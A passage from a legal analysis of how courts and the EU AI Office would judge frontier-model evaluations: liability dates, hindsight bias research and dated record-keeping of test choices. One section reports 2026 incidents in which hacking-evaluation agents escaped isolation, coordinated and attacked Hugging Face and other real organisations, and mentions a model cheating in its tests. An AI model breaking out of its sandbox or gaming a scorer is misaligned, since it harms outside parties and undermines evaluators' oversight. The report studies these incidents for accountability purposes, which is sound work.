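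Most open-weight licences expressly allow users to modify the model, and a claimant could argue that this is consent to the modification. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible, but a written permission goes further than that. If a general licence were enough, though, the original provider would remain responsible for thousands of versions it had never seen. A court would more likely require consent to the particular change. Without that consent, it would probably treat a company that substantially modifies the model and markets the result as the manufacturer of its own version.

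The Directive may not apply. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers may be acting commercially, because the Directive covers free products too. The recitals also say that mere source code is information, not a product. They don't mention model weights, which are data files but determine what the software does when it runs.

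### National transposition

A directive needs national legislation before an injured person can use it against a company, and many countries are late. Two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 more member states as under way, and 13, including France and Spain, as having made no significant progress. That count leaves out Germany's new Act, which Germany published on 27 October and which applies to products released from 9 December (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

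In a country that is late in implementing the Directive, courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording of that law allows, but they can't apply the Directive itself against a private company. If the hospital were in Spain and Spain had still not implemented the Directive, the patient might have to rely on the old rules, under which the defence depends on what was known at the time of release. A German patient could rely on the period of control. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years even in countries that implement on time, because older products stay under the old law.

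The defence can also vary between member states. They may keep existing rules that deny it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and may introduce new rules for specific categories of products if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the 1985 Directive, and Hungary limits it for medicines. A state that denied it for AI systems would make a provider liable even for defects that nobody could have found, whichever date the court used.

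The United Kingdom still applies the statute that the Court of Justice examined in 1997. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### The United States: knowledge at sale and warnings afterwards

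In American product cases, "state of the art" usually refers to a manufacturer's defence that nobody could have known of the danger, or built a safer product, at the time of sale. New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected that argument, then largely accepted it two years later.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers said that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the products. The court struck out this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also doubted that juries could reliably decide what science might have discovered decades earlier, since experts would be arguing about hypothetical research. A trial about which harness a provider might have built in 2026 would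 raise much the same problem.

The same court retreated in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), which concerned an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth. It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a drug manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew or should have known about when it distributed the drug. The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available. If it learns of a danger later, it must warn as soon as is reasonably feasible.

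Massachusetts abandoned its hindsight rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. Its highest court decided that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale and could not have been discovered by reasonable testing before marketing. The court holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in the field, and they have a continuing duty to warn of dangers they discover later. The injured woman still kept her award because the jury had also found the manufacturer negligent.

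The words about reasonable testing matter most to a developer of AI models. If a competent evaluation before release would have found the hacking ability, a court following *Vassallo* would treat the developer as if it had known about it, even if the developer had tested too little to find it.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law published in 1998, sets out four conditions for a duty to warn after sale. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people to warn and to assume that they don't know of the risk. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning. Not every state accepts the duty. According to the Restatement's comments, sellers of most products need not monitor them constantly, and prescription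 drugs are the main exception.

This duty to warn fits some AI risks poorly. A company that sells a faulty ladder can write to its customers, who will then stop using it. A provider that tells all its customers that its model is unexpectedly good at hacking also informs the criminals among them. The potential victims, such as hospitals, may never have used the model, and a warning would help them less than the provider adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Under the Restatement, however, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall or the seller starts one and carries it out carelessly.

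American courts are still deciding how far product liability law applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, so far as they concerned the design of its app.

### One evaluation choice under each rule

Suppose the provider chose in December 2026 to use its existing harness, and the injury occurred in August 2027. The table shows what would follow from that choice if the better harness had appeared in November 2026 and if it had appeared in June 2027.

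| Rule | Question for the decision-maker | Harness published in November 2026 | Harness published in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 101 fine | Could the provider have been unaware that its conduct fell short? | Fine possible if the team could have used the harness by January | No fine for the release test; possible for failing to react |
| Negligence | What would a reasonable provider have done with the knowledge of that day? | Possibly negligent, even if no competitor used the harness | Release test not negligent; delay after June may be |
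| 1985 Directive | Could accessible knowledge have revealed the defect at release? | Defence probably fails | Defence probably succeeds |
| 2024 Directive, hosted model | Could it have done so at release or while the provider had control? | Defence probably fails | Defence probably fails |
| 2024 Directive, open weights | The same | Defence probably fails | Depends on whether control continued after release |
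| *Feldman* and *Vassallo* | Should the provider have known at sale, and did it warn of later discoveries? | Liability likely if reasonable testing would have included the harness | Liability only for failing to warn after June |
| *Beshada* | Was the product dangerous without a warning, whatever anyone knew? | Liable | Liable |

The rows on product liability apply only if the court has already found that the model was defective and caused the injury. Proving this may be the hardest part of the patient's case, because criminals carried out the attack. Under the 2024 Directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but the patient must first show that people are entitled to expect a general-purpose model not to help with hacking.

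As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier model evaluation met the standard of any of these dates. No court can have ruled under the new Directive, because it doesn't yet cover any product. But claims about testing have reached American courts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. Under the *Vassallo* approach, a court would have to decide what reasonable testing before GPT-4o's launch would have revealed with the methods available in spring 2024.

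## Hindsight bias in judging evaluation choices

Negligence law, the rules on fines and several product liability rules require a court or regulator to judge a provider by what was known at an earlier date. But courts and regulators already know that something went wrong, which makes the harm look more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It can make the choice of a governing date almost meaningless, because a judge may correctly choose the release date and still assess the evaluation as if anyone could have foreseen the incident that day.

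### The original experiments

Research on the bias began with a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an event they probably didn't know, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of the four read a false ending.

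Students who had read no ending gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an ending roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the effect tended to be larger for endings that otherwise seemed unlikely.

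Being told the ending also changed which facts the students considered important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students without an ending rated this fact 4.28, those told the British had won rated it 5.78, and those told the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An investigator who reads a provider's old emails after an accident also has to judge which facts are important.

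Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what others who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who had been told an ending rated it 8.7 points more likely, on average, than those who had not. A court has almost the same task when it asks what a reasonable provider would have expected.

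People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Two weeks to six months after the visits, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who testifies that she had always worried about a particular attack may be sincere but wrong, so a note written before release is better evidence.

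### How large and how reliable the effect is

Hindsight bias is usually moderate in size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a person who doesn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if knowledge made no difference. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), described the overall effect as small. Its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 figure.

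Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 preprint by Seda and colleagues, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined.

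These replications used short stories with emotionally neutral endings, so they are weak evidence of how people judge a case in which a patient has suffered a lasting injury. According to Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, research on auditors, whom courts also judge after a failure, suggests that the bias grows with the severity of the outcome. Experiments that use legal cases are a better guide to what a court would do.

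### Jurors and judges

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the bias on a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice and debris could collect under the bridge and flood the land upstream unless an operator raised it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under Judge Hand's formula, hiring the operator was reasonable only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent.

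Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee deciding, before any flood, whether a city should hire an operator, and 24 per cent chose to hire one. Another 26 students heard the same evidence and the same formula but acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57.7 per cent found the city liable for not hiring an operator. Most of the jurors therefore judged the city negligent for making the same choice as three quarters of the committee members.

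Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. The jurors were students who decided alone, and nobody instructed them on the plaintiff's burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. Students who reached the same verdict gave similar probabilities in both groups, so some may have reached their verdict first and then chosen a figure above or below 10 per cent to match.

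Hindsight bias matters most in close cases. In the earlier example, an extra hacking evaluation cost 300,000 euros and had an expected benefit of 100,000 euros, so skipping it was reasonable. If hindsight doubled the judge's estimate of the probability, the expected benefit would be 200,000 euros and skipping it would still be reasonable. The largest increase in Fischhoff's experiment was a factor of 3.5, which would raise the benefit to 350,000 euros and make the provider negligent. Nobody knows whether these factors apply to a risk as small as the 1 in 10,000 in that example, because the students had rated his endings as 6 to 44 per cent likely.

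Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent hindsight bias. In a 2016 study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges with one to eight years of experience, and randomly chose which of them learned the outcome. Those who knew it considered the harm significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often, and the difference in judged foreseeability explained the difference in verdicts.

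When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable, they found no significant difference between judges who knew the outcome and judges who did not. They suspected that the question was too vague, since judges who knew the outcome would think of that harm while the others had to guess. A court reviewing an AI evaluation should therefore define the harm before it asks about foreseeability. Almost any provider can foresee that someone will misuse a model, but far fewer could foresee that criminals would use it against a particular kind of hospital software.

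Judges can sometimes resist the bias. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments in which 900 American state and federal judges decided whether the police had enough evidence to justify a search. Some judges decided in foresight, as they would when the police apply for a warrant. Others decided in hindsight, as they would when ruling on what the police found in a search without a warrant. The two groups made similar rulings.

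A possible explanation is that the case law on searches specifies in some detail which facts can justify a search, so judges rely less on a general sense of how likely the outcome was. Negligence law has no comparable list. If this explanation is right, a dated register of expected evaluation methods would protect providers better than a general instruction to ignore the outcome. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and the difference may have other causes.

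### What an incident proves about an evaluation

A court can't ignore the outcome, because it can be evidence. If a bridge collapses, it becomes more likely that the engineer made a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin 2016) argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decisions and that courts should ask how much weight to give those outcomes. It says courts currently handle such information in a "scattershot fashion".

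Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can justify revising an estimate of how likely it was. If a historian knows that the Gurkhas won two of four nearly identical wars and then learns that they won a fifth, the historian can reasonably raise the estimate of their chances from two in four to three in five. Hindsight bias means raising the estimate by more than the new information justifies, usually without noticing.

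Bayes' rule shows how much an incident should change someone's mind:

odds after the incident = odds before × (chance of an incident if the evaluation was inadequate ÷ chance if it was adequate)

Here "inadequate" means that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art on the governing date. Suppose the AI Office knows from experience that 20 per cent of hacking evaluations are inadequate, so the odds that a given evaluation is inadequate are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. An inadequately evaluated model has a 3 per cent chance of contributing to a serious attack within a year. Good tests also miss things, so an adequately evaluated model still has a 1 per cent chance. An attack therefore triples the odds that the evaluation was inadequate to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent. The Office has good reason to investigate, but the evaluation was still more likely adequate than not.

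The result depends on how closely the incident relates to the test. If the attack used exactly the ability that the evaluation should have measured, an incident might be ten times as likely after a poor evaluation as after a good one, and the probability that the evaluation was poor would rise from 20 to 71 per cent. If the criminals used the model only to translate their ransom note, the incident would be equally likely in either case, and the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

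An incident is weaker evidence of an inadequate evaluation when the model is widely used. Suppose 100 large customers run the model, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of an incident if the evaluation was inadequate and a 1 per cent chance if it was adequate. At least one incident is then 95 per cent likely after an inadequate evaluation and 63 per cent likely after an adequate one. Knowing that at least one incident occurred multiplies the odds that the evaluation was inadequate by only about 1.5, which raises the probability from 20 to 27 per cent. A regulator that investigates only after an incident will mostly see widely used models, for which a single incident is the weakest evidence.

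Direct evidence about the evaluation can easily outweigh the evidence from the incident. In the example with one deployment, suppose a reviewer finds that the provider searched the literature until shortly before release and used the strongest harness available. Suppose also that a reviewer would find this in 90 per cent of adequate evaluations and 10 per cent of inadequate ones. The odds that the evaluation was inadequate then fall from 0.75 to 0.083, and the probability falls from 43 to 8 per cent.

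A judge making this calculation could also count the attack twice. After raising the probability to 43 per cent because of the attack, the judge might read the provider's file with the attack in mind and find every doubt in the file significant. The file should affect the estimate only through what it would have shown a reader who knew nothing of the attack.

An incident is also much better evidence about the model than about what the provider could have known. It can show that the model was dangerous in January, but whether anyone had a way to discover this then depends on which methods had been published and on the provider's own results.

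The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has enough data on AI incidents to supply real ones. A court can still use the example's structure, because anyone who relies on the incident must then explain why such an incident would be rarer after a good evaluation.

### Why a rejected test looks obvious afterwards

Suppose the provider's team found 60 published hacking tests in December 2026 and had time to run eight. The 52 it left out included a benchmark for breaking into remote maintenance software. In August 2027 criminals enter the hospital's network through such software, and an investigator finds an email in which an engineer recommended that benchmark. The email looks like a clear warning that the provider ignored.

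To judge how clear the warning was, the investigator has to look for emails about the other 51 tests. If engineers recommended 20 of them equally strongly, the email is weak evidence about the provider's care. At four staff-days per test, running all 60 would have taken 240 staff-days, compared with 32 for the eight the provider ran. It is fairer to ask whether a competent team that saw all 60 tests, without knowing about the hospital, would have put this one among the first eight.

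Sometimes the need for that benchmark was clear before the incident. If the provider knew that hospitals were connecting the model to maintenance software, the Code's duty to match the tools in expected use pointed directly to that benchmark. The same is true if every competitor ran it. A provider shouldn't be able to dismiss every criticism as hindsight bias, but only facts available before the incident can defeat that defence.

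Better methods bias reviewers in a similar way. Once the June 2027 harness has raised the model's score from 10 to 35 per cent, it is hard to see the original result of 4 out of 40 tasks as an honest measurement. A reviewer can compare the increase with what the provider could have expected from its retests of older models, whose scores had risen by factors of up to 3. The actual factor of 3.5 was only slightly larger, so the provider would still have to explain why it left such a small margin.

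Hindsight can also favour a provider. If nothing goes wrong, few people examine a weak evaluation, and its author may take the lack of incidents as proof of quality. In the example with one deployment, a year without an incident lowers the probability that the evaluation was inadequate only from 20 to 19.7 per cent. The AI Office would therefore learn more by reviewing a random selection of evaluations every year than by reviewing only those followed by an incident.

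### When tests reached real systems

Several evaluations caused incidents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

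Broadly, the companies had relied on a separation between the test and the outside world that didn't work as intended. Neither their reliance on it nor its failure settles whether they should have known this beforehand. Someone could have found a misconfigured network in April with the tools available then, so the defence that science had not yet advanced far enough is weak. Whether a company was careless depends on how thoroughly it checked the configuration and on what evaluators normally checked at the time.

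The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. METR had reported in June how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its tests. That report concerned only cheating inside a test, and a model that copies an answer from its own test environment has not shown that it will attack another company. METR later concluded that the agents in the attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and the June report now reads like a prediction of the attack.

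These incidents also limit what later developers can claim. A team that designed a hacking evaluation in March 2026 could perhaps treat an attack on an outside company as a remote possibility, but a team that designs one in December cannot, because developers and outside investigators have since published accounts of such attacks. If both teams use the same weak isolation, the second is much easier to find negligent. A judge who learns of both cases in 2029 may find it hard to keep in mind how much less was known in March.

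### Legal limits on arguing from the outcome

Some court rules prevent an outcome from deciding a case by itself. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), the Court of Justice considered a 2019 attack on Bulgaria's tax agency, in which hackers published the personal data of more than six million people online. One of the people affected sued the agency for compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data.

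The Court ruled on 14 December 2023 that a breach by outsiders is not enough in itself to show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. A national court must examine the measures themselves in light of the risks of the data processing. Data protection law requires appropriate security and lists the state of the art among the factors that determine it, so the same reasoning could apply to Article 55 of the AI Act. If it does, the attack on the hospital would not by itself prove that the provider's evaluation was inadequate.

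The same judgment is less favourable to the provider on the burden of proof, because the Court held that the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. An organisation that lost its records would therefore struggle to do this, even though the breach alone would not prove that the measures were inappropriate. In proceedings for a fine under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission would ordinarily have to prove the infringement. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove the defect unless one of the directive's presumptions applies.

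American federal courts have a narrower rule, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When a company makes an improvement that would have made an earlier harm less likely, a plaintiff can't use that improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. A court may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes this.

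If the provider adopts the stronger harness and adds safeguards in September 2027, after the attack in August, Rule 407 bars the patient from using either change to prove negligence. If it instead adopted the harness in July and then did nothing about the result, the rule doesn't apply, because the change came before the injury. The rule also doesn't stop the patient from showing that the university published the harness in June, since the publication isn't the provider's repair.

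Retesting after an incident is less protected than repairs. Many federal courts distinguish a company's investigation of an accident from the repairs that follow, and admit the investigation. A jury could therefore hear about a score of 35 per cent from a retest in September, even though it could not hear about the new safeguards. The court could exclude the score under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The argument for exclusion is strong if the score comes from a method that didn't exist at release, but weak if it shows what an available method would have found.

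State courts apply their own rules. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. A developer facing such a claim in California over a defective model might have to explain its later improvements to the jury.

### Remedies and their tested effects

Telling people about the bias does little. Kamin and Rachlinski gave another 25 jurors the flood case with a warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event could have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56.0 per cent found the city liable, compared with 57.7 per cent without the warning. Appeals to try harder and rewards for unbiased answers had also failed in earlier experiments that they review. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*,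 quotes a study of lawsuits against auditors that calls the search for remedies "largely unsuccessful".

More demanding methods work better. Kneer and Skoczeń compared three of them in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, using a series of ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. Some participants read that the year stays dry, and others read that a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table shows how much harsher the judgments were after the flood, in standard deviations.

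| What participants received | Negligence | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| The story and its outcome | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A request to estimate the risk before learning the outcome | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Both possible endings, with the real one identified | Not significant | 0.48 |
| An expert's statement that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent | 0.28, not significant | 0.38 |

Estimating the risk beforehand produced an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Seeing both endings and hearing from the expert removed the significant effect on negligence, and did so again in a second story, about a speeding driver. But more than half the participants who heard the expert still put the chance of a flood above 5 per cent.

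The expert's effect would be harder to reproduce at trial, because participants in the experiment received one undisputed figure. In court, each side would hire its own expert, and experts who know about the incident can suffer from the same bias. A probability that the provider or an outside evaluator recorded before release avoids that bias, although the provider has an interest in recording a low one.

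A requirement to argue for the other outcome would be easier to introduce. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the instructions that worked in earlier studies made people state reasons why things could have gone differently, while their own jurors only had to think about them. A court or the AI Office could require a written paragraph on how the same evaluation might have preceded a year without incidents, citing supporting facts from the file. Oeberst and Goeckenjan consider this kind of exercise one of the most effective remedies, but note that nobody had tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence.

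Courts could also hide the outcome by splitting the trial, considering the defendant's conduct first and the harm later. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies suggesting that split trials may lead juries to find less liability. However, courts usually split trials to separate liability from damages, and jurors would still guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think separating conduct from harm is impossible in German criminal negligence cases, because the court has to decide whether the defendant could foresee the harm that occurred.

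Lowering the standard of care is a poor remedy for hindsight bias. Bigus and Georgiou show in a mathematical model that auditors who expect biased judges will do too much checking. Capping auditors' liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally doesn't correct this efficiently. AI providers could similarly run many tests that look good in court but add little information about their AI models.

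Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. A panel judging an AI evaluation could receive the provider's file up to the day of release, without any later papers or news of the incident. It would decide which tests it would have required and whether the results justified the release. The court or the AI Office could add the files of two similar models that had caused no harm, so the panel couldn't assume every model it reviewed had caused harm.

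Kneer and Skoczeń's work gives some support to this comparison. When 84 people saw the farmer with the flood and the farmer without it side by side, about 80 per cent gave the two cases flood probabilities within five percentage points of each other. People seem to agree that the outcome shouldn't matter when they can see it is the only difference. No published experiment appears to have tried such a panel on AI evaluations, so its effect there is unknown.

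Publicity is the main obstacle to a blind report. Oeberst and Goeckenjan accept that blinding is impossible in a famous case, and a serious attack involving one of a dozen frontier models would be famous. Qualified panellists would probably recognise the model from its test results even without its name.

The AI Office can avoid hindsight bias by judging some of a provider's choices before any incident occurs. When it receives the Model Report, it could comment on the cut-off date, the tests that the provider left out and the safety margin. If an incident followed, a court could consider what the Office had thought of those choices at the time. The Office doesn't have the staff to do this for every model, and providers might treat its silence as approval, so it would have to say which reports it had reviewed.

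If a provider records its final scores but not the tests it considered and rejected, a panel or regulator can't tell whether the provider reasonably left out a test or overlooked it, and will have to judge the choice using what it learned afterwards.

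## Keeping a dated record, with a worked timeline

EU law requires providers to record how they evaluated a model and what they found. It doesn't expressly require them to record when they searched for methods or which ones they rejected. A later reader needs both facts to judge an evaluation by what the provider could have known at the time.

### What providers have to keep

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a record of adversarial testing. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The only date Annex XI requires is the model's release date.

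For signatories, Measure 10.1 of the Code covers the same documentation, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. They must keep a detailed description of the evaluations, their results and their strategies for at least ten years after release. A later paragraph covers key decisions and the justifications for choosing a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, but gives no retention period. Read literally, it would let a provider delete its reasons after a few years and keep only the results. A provider that expects to defend its choices should keep both for at least ten years.

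Signatories may leave the justifications scattered and compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but an engineer's reasons may exist only in chat messages that the company deletes automatically after 90 days.

The Model Report must describe how the provider ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are often too few to reveal an error. If a software bug spoils one run in ten, five samples will include a spoiled run only about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^5), and it takes 29 samples to reach 95 per cent. The provider should therefore keep every output from its own evaluations. It may not store or analyse the outputs of external evaluators without their express permission, so its contracts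 should require the evaluators to keep their own.

Each update to a Model Report or Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the document changed. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* notes that under the Transparency Chapter, providers must keep earlier versions of their model documentation for at least ten years after release. The Safety and Security Chapter has no equivalent provision for old Model Reports, but a provider should keep them anyway, because a changelog can't show a judge the full text that applied on a given day.

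### A log of methods

Suppose a provider begins testing a model on 4 January 2027 and plans to release it on 15 February. It uses a public set of 100 hacking tasks. Its level of concern is a score of 40 per cent, and it accepts scores up to 30 per cent to leave a safety margin. It stops adding new harnesses on 11 January and new prompts on 8 February, but after those dates it still adds any harness or prompt that could reverse the risk decision.

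The provider searches for new methods every Monday and records the sources and search terms each time. Three entries in its log look like this:

| Date of entry | Method | Decision | Reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Harness A, published November 2026 | Use | Solved more trial tasks than two alternatives | Next release |
| 5 January | Benchmark B, published August 2026 | Reject | 61 of its 80 tasks appear in the model's training data | When its developers publish new tasks |
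| 27 January | Harness C, published 20 January 2027 | Leave out of this release | Crashed on 60 of 100 tasks; solved 9 of the other 40, against 8 with harness A | 15 March |

Each entry should also name the person who decided, give the exact version of the model and harness, and word the reason carefully. The trial of harness C showed that the team couldn't yet run it properly, so it would be wrong to record that the harness "made no difference" when nobody knew what it would do on the 60 tasks that crashed.

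### Conditions that end the justification

Measure 7.2, point 2, requires the Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. By writing this list, the provider partly decides in advance which events will oblige it to update the report. It must do so by release day, even if the full report comes later.

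An outsider should be able to check whether a condition has been met, and "a significant change in capabilities" is too vague for that. The provider in the example writes that its justification fails if "independent researchers confirm a method that raises success on these tasks by half or more". The model solves 20 of the 100 tasks with harness A, so an increase of half would bring it to its limit of 30. The provider could also add conditions about use, such as customers connecting the model to industrial control systems, or about safeguards, such as a filter starting to miss more than 5 per cent of known attacks.

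The paper on harness C reported that an older model solved 8 of 15 such tasks instead of 5, a rise of 60 per cent. If the provider had written "publish" instead of "confirm", the condition would already have been met before release.

Providers have an incentive to write few, narrow conditions, but gain little by doing so. The listed conditions are only one of the Code's examples of grounds for an update, so an event the provider left out can still be grounds for one. The AI Office also receives the list, normally without redactions, and could ask why the provider required confirmation when it already had a paper claiming a 60 per cent rise.

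### How such records fail

Some providers will write the record only after something has gone wrong. The Code's recital on incident reporting rejects this for incidents because by then the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The same reasoning applies to evaluation choices. People who know about an incident will also remember their doubts as stronger than they were.

A record compiled late is also hard to finish in time. According to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the procedure for fines has been in force since 10 August 2026. A provider may have as little as 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and its written answer can't exceed 50 pages. Annexes that serve only as evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider can attach a log from January in full.

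Backdating a log could be worse than having none. The European Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, even if the evaluation was good. A provider can protect an honest log with a qualified electronic time stamp from an approved company. EU law presumes that the date on such a stamp is accurate and that nobody has altered the data since. Later corrections should be new entries with their own dates.

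Other records list only the methods that the provider adopted. Measure 10.1 makes this easy, because it calls for justifications of the methods a signatory relies on and covers rejected methods only if rejecting them was a "key decision". Leaving out rejected methods saves very little work. If a team considers 60 tests and runs eight, writing a ten-minute note on each of the other 52 takes less than nine hours. The Code's recitals call for documentation in proportion to the risk, so one line is enough for an obsolete test.

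A careful log is also much less useful if nobody checks it against new research. The provider should put one person in charge of the searches and record even those that find nothing, since an empty result dated 1 March shows that someone looked. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't present as its own recommendation, lists events that call for a light test of the model, including each doubling of effective compute and access to new tools. A provider could search for new methods and add a log entry on the same occasions.

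### The timeline

The provider releases the model on 15 February. On 10 May it adds tools that let the model run commands on remote computers. On 1 June a university group reports that it has reproduced the gains from harness C, and that the model now solves 45 of the 100 tasks. On 3 September criminals use the model to disrupt an ambulance service's dispatch system, and a patient who waits too long for help suffers a permanent injury. A court hears her claim in 2030.

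In the table, "text" marks an answer that comes directly from the wording of the Code or the Product Liability Directive. "Inference" marks a conclusion drawn from that wording, which a lawyer could dispute. The business-day counts do not account for public holidays.

| Date | Methods that count | What the provider has to do, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January: testing begins | At least the state of the art (text), judged by what the team can use competently before release (inference) | Confirm the Framework by 1 February at the latest (text). Write down the cut-off dates now (inference) |
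| 20 January: harness C appears | Harness C, if the team can make it work in time (inference) | Try it and log the result before release (inference). Allow for under-elicitation in the safety margin (text) |
| 15 February: release | Methods usable by this day (inference) | Finish the full assessment first. Deliver the Model Report the same day, or by 8 March with an interim report and the AI Office's good-faith view (text) |
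| 10 May: new tools | At least the state of the art again, if the change is material (text), now including harness C (inference) | Finish a new assessment and the updated report before 10 May (text). Start testing by 5 April (inference) |
| 1 June: reproduction | Harness C and any other method usable during the new assessment (inference) | Update the Model Report within a reasonable time (text), here by about 20 July (inference). Keep the model on the market only if its risks are acceptable (text) |
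| 3 September: incident | Earlier evaluations keep their own dates; a new assessment uses the methods of that autumn (inference) | Send a first incident report two to 15 days after learning of the model's role, depending on the harm (text) |
| 2030: claim | For negligence, the methods of each decision; for product liability, knowledge available up to the injury (inference) | Disclose relevant evidence if the court orders it (text) |

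### Was it right to leave out harness C?

The team finds harness C in its weekly search on 25 January, leaving 15 business days before release, five fewer than in the Code's example of an appropriate testing period. The team tries the harness for two days, can't get it to run on most tasks and leaves it out. This decision is defensible because the provider can show what it tried and why it stopped.

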